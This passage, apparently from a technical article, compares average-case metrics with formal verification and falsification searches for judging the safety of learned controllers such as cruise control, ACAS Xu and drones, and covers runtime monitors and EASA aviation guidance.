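| Cruise, traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Cruise, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cruise, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Cruise, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Fuel, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Fuel, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Fuel, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

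The searches found at least one violation for every cruise controller, so all four are unsafe in the simulated model. In total, the fewest attempts succeeded against DDPG, followed by SAC, then the traditional controller, then TD3. The traditional controller ranked third even though it was the best at holding its speed.

This order depends heavily on the search algorithm. TD3 looks by far the worst under Nelder–Mead, but simulated annealing found no violation for it and at least one for each of the others. For fuel control, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES found violations for PPO and A2C but not for the traditional controller, while simulated annealing and SOAR did the opposite. An evaluator who used only one of these algorithms could therefore rank the traditional controller above or below PPO and A2C, depending on which one they chose.

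The number of search attempts that find a failure also doesn't measure the probability of failure. A search that follows falling scores would find a tiny failure region more easily if scores fall steadily toward it than a large one surrounded by high-scoring inputs. Ordinary runs might still reach the large region more often.

The wind turbine results are harder to explain. Under random inputs, the learned controllers did worse than the traditional one on the safety rule. The searches then found failures in the traditional controller in 80 of 120 attempts, but none in the two learned ones. If both tests used the same controllers and inputs, the searches missed failures that random testing had found. But the tests may have differed, because Song and colleagues planned to search only controllers that had not failed in the random runs.

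### When a search finds nothing

If 300 independent random runs contain no failure, the failure probability under their distribution is below about 1.5% at 99% confidence. A directed search of 300 simulations gives no such bound, because the algorithm chooses each input based on earlier results and may run every simulation in a harmless region. The searches that found no failure in a chemical reactor's learned controllers therefore don't show how well those controllers perform, although *RQ2*, the benchmark's web page about these searches, treats them as some proof.

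According to the same page, learned controllers may produce more local minima, which are inputs where every small change raises the score even though much lower scores exist elsewhere. A search can get stuck at these inputs, so a learned controller may seem safer only because its failures are harder to find. Gradient search similarly made some of the 780 navigation policies look safer than the verifier did.

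A search can help estimate the probability of failure if the evaluator corrects for how the search chose its runs. Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 runs, and every failure begins in the same 1% of starting states. A thousand ordinary runs would contain 0.1 failures on average, while a thousand runs from that 1% would contain about ten. Multiplying the observed failure rate of 1% by the 1% share of starting states gives 1 in 10,000. The evaluator must also draw some runs from the other 99%, or the estimate will leave out any failures there.

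Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* to test agents for simulated driving and humanoid control. A well-trained agent fails too rarely for a predictor to learn from its failures, so they trained one on the failures of weaker, related agents. They used the predictor to choose situations for testing the final agent, then corrected the estimated failure rate for that choice. They report finding failures and estimating their rates orders of magnitude faster than with ordinary random testing. The corrected estimate is still an average over the original distribution, so the method gives a more precise estimate of the same average-case metric.

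### Model checking before the search

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal tool to decide where to search for failures. The method groups similar states from recorded runs and builds a graph of how often the controller moves from one group to another. A model checker, a program that tests such graphs against logical rules, then checks whether the controller has at least a required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe group.

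If the model checker finds no violation, the method starts new runs from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. If the recorded data already cover those states well, it alters them to reach situations that the data cover poorly. The researchers tested the method on two navigation tasks and on insulin dosing for a simulated patient with diabetes, with a limit of 100 runs. They report that it found significantly more violations, and a wider variety of them, than searches guided by uncertainty alone or risk alone.

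Its findings are less certain than its use of a formal tool might suggest. The graph merges similar states, so a path through it can join parts of different runs into a sequence that no real run follows. A violation in the graph therefore does not prove the controller unsafe, although Le and colleagues conclude that it does. During the search, the algorithm also records a violation when a learned estimate of future safety cost exceeds a threshold, which may happen in a run that would have ended safely.

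The method also comes with a guarantee that the chance of missing any violation is at most δ. The guarantee assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a state marked as high-risk, but Le and colleagues introduce the search because the graph may omit critical transitions. It also assumes a limit on the error of the learned risk estimate in every state, which would itself need verification. The guarantee contains no term for the number of runs, so the bound is the same after one run as after 100.

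## How to read two rankings that disagree

An average-case metric and a formal proof may rank two controllers differently because the controllers behave differently in different situations. The evaluator then has to decide which behaviour matters more. The rankings may also disagree because the verification was partly inconclusive or the evaluator ran too few tests, in which case better measurements may resolve the disagreement.

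### Seven causes of disagreement

Seven causes account for the disagreements in the cases above:

- Weighting: an average counts each state by how often runs visit it, while a violation rate counts it by volume.
- Aggregation: a mean can stay low despite a rare failure, while a single failure changes a pass-or-fail verdict.
- Rule: one measure may count collisions while the other checks a stand-in, such as a ban on driving forward near an obstacle.
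- Horizon: a proof may cover 15 steps and the average 500.
- Model: the proof may assume perfect sensors or simplified motion.
- Undecided results: a controller may score badly only because the verifier could not finish.
- Sampling noise: a small difference between two averages may be due to chance.

| Case | Disagreement | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 navigation policies | All had high success rates, but 778 broke a rule | Weighting, aggregation | Rule |
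| Four ways to train a Turtlebot | Cost-penalised PPO had a lower safety cost than plain PPO but broke the forward rule more | Unclear: noise or weighting | Rule |
| ACAS Xu | The networks did about as well as the table in simulation, but a search found collisions they cause | Aggregation | Weighting, noise; nobody verified the table |
| Drone in three dimensions | MBPPO led PPO-PID in proofs but not in sampled runs | Undecided results | None needed |
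| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | MBPPO led CAP over 50 steps but not over 500 | Horizon | None needed |
| Racing car | One verified controller always crashed on the uncovered track, while an unverified one usually did not | Model | Undecided results |
| Cruise control | The traditional controller held its speed best, but searches broke its safety rule more often than those of two learned controllers | Rule | Choice of search algorithm |

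If the rankings disagree because the two methods differ in weighting, aggregation or horizon, the disagreement reflects real differences between the controllers. Both scores are correct, and more computing time will not make the rankings agree. Undecided results and sampling noise are limits of the measurements, so a disagreement they cause could disappear with a tighter verifier or more runs.

A disagreement caused by a stand-in rule can reflect a real difference between controllers or a fault in the measurement. A network that breaks the rule does choose the forbidden action, but that action may never lead to a collision. A wrong model is a fault in the measurement, but it can reveal a real difference. On the racing track, for example, lost lidar rays affected the controllers very differently, and the original proofs did not include them.

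### Six checks, in order

An evaluator can look for these causes with six checks. The early ones often make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Match the initial set, the horizon and the definition of harm. The evaluator starts the test runs inside the region that the proof covers, stops them at the proof's last step and counts the same event. Changing the runs is usually quicker than producing a new proof. For one of the docking spacecraft, this explains the whole conflict, because all its failures began outside the proof region.

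2. Separate counterexamples from undecided results. Each controller gets a range, not a single score. The lower end counts only demonstrated violations, and the upper end adds everything the verifier left open. If two ranges overlap, the verifier has not established which controller is worse.

3. Replay the counterexamples in the closed loop. The evaluator starts the system in the failing state and lets the controller run. For a lidar robot, this means finding an arrangement of walls that produces the failing readings, and there may be none. A harmless replay clears only that starting state, not its neighbours.

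4. Estimate how often runs reach the violating region. If all harm begins there, the chance of harm in a run cannot exceed the chance of entering the region. When ordinary runs enter it too rarely to count, the evaluator can sample it more heavily and correct the estimate, as Uesato and colleagues did.

5. Repeat the verification with another verifier or finer splitting, concentrating on the undecided pieces. If the order changes, the verifier caused the disagreement. Opposite definite answers from two supposedly sound tools reveal a bug in at least one of them.

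6. Put confidence intervals on the averages. This comes last because the earlier checks may change which runs the evaluator should average.

For the last check, it helps to run both controllers from the same starting states and record which runs each one fails. In the ACAS Xu simulations, the networks had about 21 fewer near collisions than the table in ten million encounters. If 1,000 near collisions happened with both systems, then about 472 happened only with the table and 451 only with the networks, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 30. If the systems instead shared 1,440 near collisions, the counts would be 32 and 11. Chance would then typically produce a difference of less than 7, and the networks' lead would be convincing. The published totals do not show how many near collisions the systems shared.

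### The checks applied to A, B and C

The invented controllers A, B and C show how the checks work together. A errs in a narrow band that runs often enter, B errs in a wide band that runs rarely enter, and C never errs, but its proof is incomplete.

The expected cost is an average per 100-step run, while the violation rate covers single decisions, so the evaluator first divides the expected cost by 100. This does not change the order of the controllers.

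By violation rate, A is definitely ahead of B, but C's place is open because its rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

A replay confirms the counterexamples for A and B, because in this example a wrong action is itself the harm. The result could change if the harm were a crash that requires three wrong actions in a row. If the state moves 0.05 along the line per step, it spends at most one step in A's band, which is 0.02 wide, and eight steps in B's, which is 0.4 wide. A would then never crash and B would crash whenever it crossed its band, so A would be safer by both measures.

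With the original definition of harm, the reversal is due entirely to the visit frequencies. If visits are independent, about 98% of 100-step runs with A contain an error, compared with about 8% for B.

The fifth check matters only for C. Finer splitting never completes the proof, but an exact solver does and reduces C's range to 0%. An evaluator who tried only finer splitting would have wrongly concluded that the question was too hard to settle.

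In 1,000 independent visits, A would make about 40 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%. B would most likely make none or one, which puts its error rate below about 0.6%. Noise therefore does not explain the difference between A and B, but the same sample could easily fail to distinguish B from C. The evaluator needs about 5,750 visits, or 58 runs, for a 99% chance of seeing at least one error from B.

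The reversal between A and B is therefore real, and weighting causes it. C's uncertain place came from the verifier.

### A proof as a gate

An evaluator who has confirmed that the difference is real still needs a rule for choosing a controller. One common rule is to reject every controller without a proof and choose the one with the best average from the rest.

The best argument for this rule is that a proof does not depend on a forecast of how often each state will occur. A property proved for every state in a region holds under any distribution over that region. The rule also prevents a controller from making up for a known fault with good performance elsewhere.

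However, a gate on a stand-in property can reject the best controller. The vehicle on a line would fail a check of single decisions even though it was safe, because it could never reach the states where it would choose badly. A gate also favours controllers that are easy to verify, so it would have rejected PPO-PID, which was safe from most of its starting region. And it may reject every candidate, even useful ones such as the ACAS Xu networks.

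Much of this objection no longer applies if the property describes the harm itself and the evaluator rejects a controller only when replaying a counterexample reproduces the violation. Undecided results are then a reason to do more verification or use a repair tool such as ReachECO. The evaluator can also limit operation to the states that the proof covers.

Stand-in properties still have some value. A state that the modelled system never enters may occur in practice after a gust of wind or a sensor fault, and a controller that acts correctly there has an extra safety margin. This is a good reason to prefer that controller when the other evidence is equal, but a weak reason to reject one that causes less harm.

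### Expected harm weighted by severity

A second rule is to choose the controller with the lowest expected harm

H = n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …

where n₁ is the average number of harms of the first kind in a run and s₁ is how severe each one is. If A's errors are scratches with severity 1, B has the lower expected harm as long as its errors are less than about 50 times as severe.

This rule can compare frequent minor harms with rare serious ones, which a pass-or-fail gate cannot do. It can also use partial proofs. C's proof leaves only the upper half of the line unverified, and runs spend 0.1% of their time there, so C averages at most 0.1 errors per run, compared with 4.0 for A. This is enough to show that C is better than A in normal use, even before an exact solver checks the upper half, but not that C is better than B, which averages 0.08.

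A few missing observations of severe harm can dominate an average-case metric. Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as severe as a scratch. After 459 runs without a crash, the crash probability could still be almost 1% at 99% confidence, which is equivalent to nearly 100 scratches per run. The evaluator also has to choose the severities, and people may reasonably disagree about them.

Averages also don't measure safety under attack. An attacker who can choose the state will choose one where the controller fails, so A and B would err every time and only C would be safe. A smaller shift in how often each state occurs can also reverse the order of A and B, as the earlier example showed.

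The evaluator can calculate expected harm under several distributions and report where the ranking changes. This helps with foreseeable shifts, such as more traffic or worse weather, but covers only the distributions the evaluator thought to include. A proof over a known region is better evidence when an attacker can choose any state in that region, though it doesn't cover conditions outside it.

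### Keeping every controller that no other beats on both measures

An evaluator who does not want to choose between the measures can discard a controller only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. A and B would both remain if they were the only candidates. Once an exact solver has verified C, C beats both A and B. If the evaluator gives C the cautious violation rate of 50%, all three remain.

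This rule doesn't require severities, and it never discards a controller that might be the best choice for someone who prefers lower values of both measures. If we compared the four Turtlebot training methods by safety cost and total violation, the rule would leave only violation-penalised PPO. Adding the number of targets reached as a third measure would bring back plain PPO, which collided most but also reached targets most often.

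But the rule may leave many controllers and no way to choose among them. If two measures ranked 780 controllers in unrelated orders, about seven would remain on average. A third unrelated measure would raise this to about 27. Noise can also affect which controllers remain, so the evaluator should discard one only when it is worse by more than the uncertainty in both scores.

The rule therefore works best for making a shortlist. An evaluator who knows the operating conditions well can then choose from that list by expected harm. A gate is better when the conditions are hard to predict and the verifier can check the harm directly. So far, such direct checks are realistic mainly for small systems.

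### Monitoring a proof's assumptions during operation

All three rules use measurements made before deployment, when nobody can be sure that the model fits. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, describe a way to check this while the system runs. They first prove safety for a model that allows several actions in most states. From the proof, software then generates two monitors, which are formulas that the system can evaluate at every step:

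- The controller monitor checks whether the proof allows a proposed action in the current state.
- The model monitor compares the state before and after an action and checks whether the change fits the model's equations.

The learning algorithm may choose only from the allowed actions as long as the last change fitted the model. If the change did not fit, the proof no longer applies and the algorithm may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe, even during training, if the real environment always fits the model.

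Their example is a car following another car. It can widen the gap with relative acceleration a, close it with relative acceleration b, or hold its relative speed if that is already zero. Let g be the gap, c the closing speed and T the time until the next decision. The monitor allows the car to close the gap only if

g − cT − bT²/2 ≥ (c + bT)² / (2a)

The left side is the gap that will remain after T seconds, and the right side is the distance the car will then need in order to stop closing that gap.

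Suppose the cars are closing at 10 metres per second, with a = 5, b = 2 and T = 1. If the car closes the gap for another second, it uses up 11 metres and then needs 14.4 more to stop closing, so the monitor allows this only when the gap is at least 25.4 metres. At 20 metres, the car has to act to widen the gap, and the model predicts that 12.5 metres will remain a second later. If the sensors measure 10.5, the model monitor reports a mismatch. The car still has enough room to avoid a collision, but the original proof no longer guarantees that it will.

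Fulton and Platzer compared monitored and ordinary learning after 100,000 training steps, from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The monitored policy never crashed, while the ordinary one crashed from 10,492 states. But the monitored policy lost track of the car ahead from 12,375 states, compared with 2,284 for the ordinary policy. Fulton and Platzer claim that monitoring reduced this problem, but their results show the opposite. The monitored policy followed the car ahead properly from only 473 states, still more than the ordinary policy's 72.

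The researchers then made the simulator differ from the model by giving the cars' relative position a 5% chance of shifting by two units. The monitored policy crashed from five starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. A modified version of the monitored policy, which tries to return to states where the model is accurate, did slightly better as the errors became more frequent. When the probability was 50%, it crashed from 34 states and the original version from 41, but with counts this small the difference could easily be chance.

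Monitor records also help relate a proof to average-case results. If the proof is correct and the controller follows it, harm can occur only in runs where an assumption fails, so the chance of harm is no greater than the chance of such a failure, which an evaluator can estimate from the records. This limit may be loose. If each step has an independent 5% chance of departing from the model, about 64% of 20-step runs contain at least one departure, although most of those runs may end safely.

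For their monitors, Fulton and Platzer assume that the system can observe its whole state directly, which the racing car could not do. Their model monitor also detects a mismatch only after it has happened, so an engineer still needs a fallback for that moment. Because a monitor changes which actions the system takes, an evaluator has to measure the average and check the proof with the monitor in place.

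### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators already ask for evidence from both testing and analysis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024), a concept paper on systems that assist people or work with them. EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first set, not definitive guidance.

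Most of the evidence comes from tests. A developer has to evaluate the trained model on separate test data, test it against each requirement, and check that it remains stable under small input changes throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant to handle. They also have to test it under adverse conditions, on inputs from outside the expected distribution, and on inputs chosen to make it fail.

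EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform in operation than in development. This limit is a statistical guarantee of the kind described earlier, with a tolerance ε and a confidence 1 − δ. One formula in the guidance calculates it from the number of training examples N and the VC dimension d, a measure of how complex the patterns are that a family of models can fit:

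√( (d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 1%, the limit is about 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take more than a billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large to be useful for neural networks, and suggests using a large test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one point at 99% confidence, but neither method rules out rare faults.

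Formal methods have a smaller role. EASA calls them promising for checking robustness but notes that they seem limited to checks around particular inputs. It suggests using them to find failing inputs to add to the training data. It also expects that developers will need specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to show that a model kept its properties when they converted it to run on aircraft hardware. Such a check compares two versions of a model and does not show that either is safe.

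Under the guidance, the system should also check during operation that its inputs stay within the expected range and distribution and that its outputs stay within their performance limits. A range check alone would not have caught the racing car's lost lidar rays, because the maximum reading of five metres is normal when no wall is near.

Cofer (2023) describes a project in which Collins and EASA tried formal methods on a network that estimates remaining useful life. They checked the network's stability and robustness, and whether its output moves in the right direction when an input changes. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

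Many of the controllers compared here learned by reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 does not cover. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, with comments open until 12 August. A separate set of proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, responds to the European Union's AI Act. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment.

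Guidance outside European aviation also combines the two kinds of evidence. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* accepts evidence from running a model or from analysing it without running it. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that frequent changes to a system make it hard to generalise from particular tests. It lists formal methods as an addition to testing.

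### What a comparison should publish

A reader can carry out most of the six checks only if the evaluator publishes the details behind both rankings:

- Both scores for every controller, measured on the same trained networks with any monitors or other adjustments in place. Averages for a training method are not enough, because two networks from the same method can behave very differently.
- The undecided share for every controller, kept apart from the counterexamples, along with the verifier, its time limit and how finely it split the region. The counterexamples themselves allow others to replay them.
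- The distribution of starting states and disturbances behind the average, the number of runs and the confidence intervals. If the controllers ran from the same starting states, the results of individual runs allow a more precise comparison.
- The initial set that the proof covers, and the share of test runs that began inside it.
- The horizon of each measure, in steps and in seconds. If the test runs last longer than the proof, the average at the proof's last step belongs next to the average for the full run.
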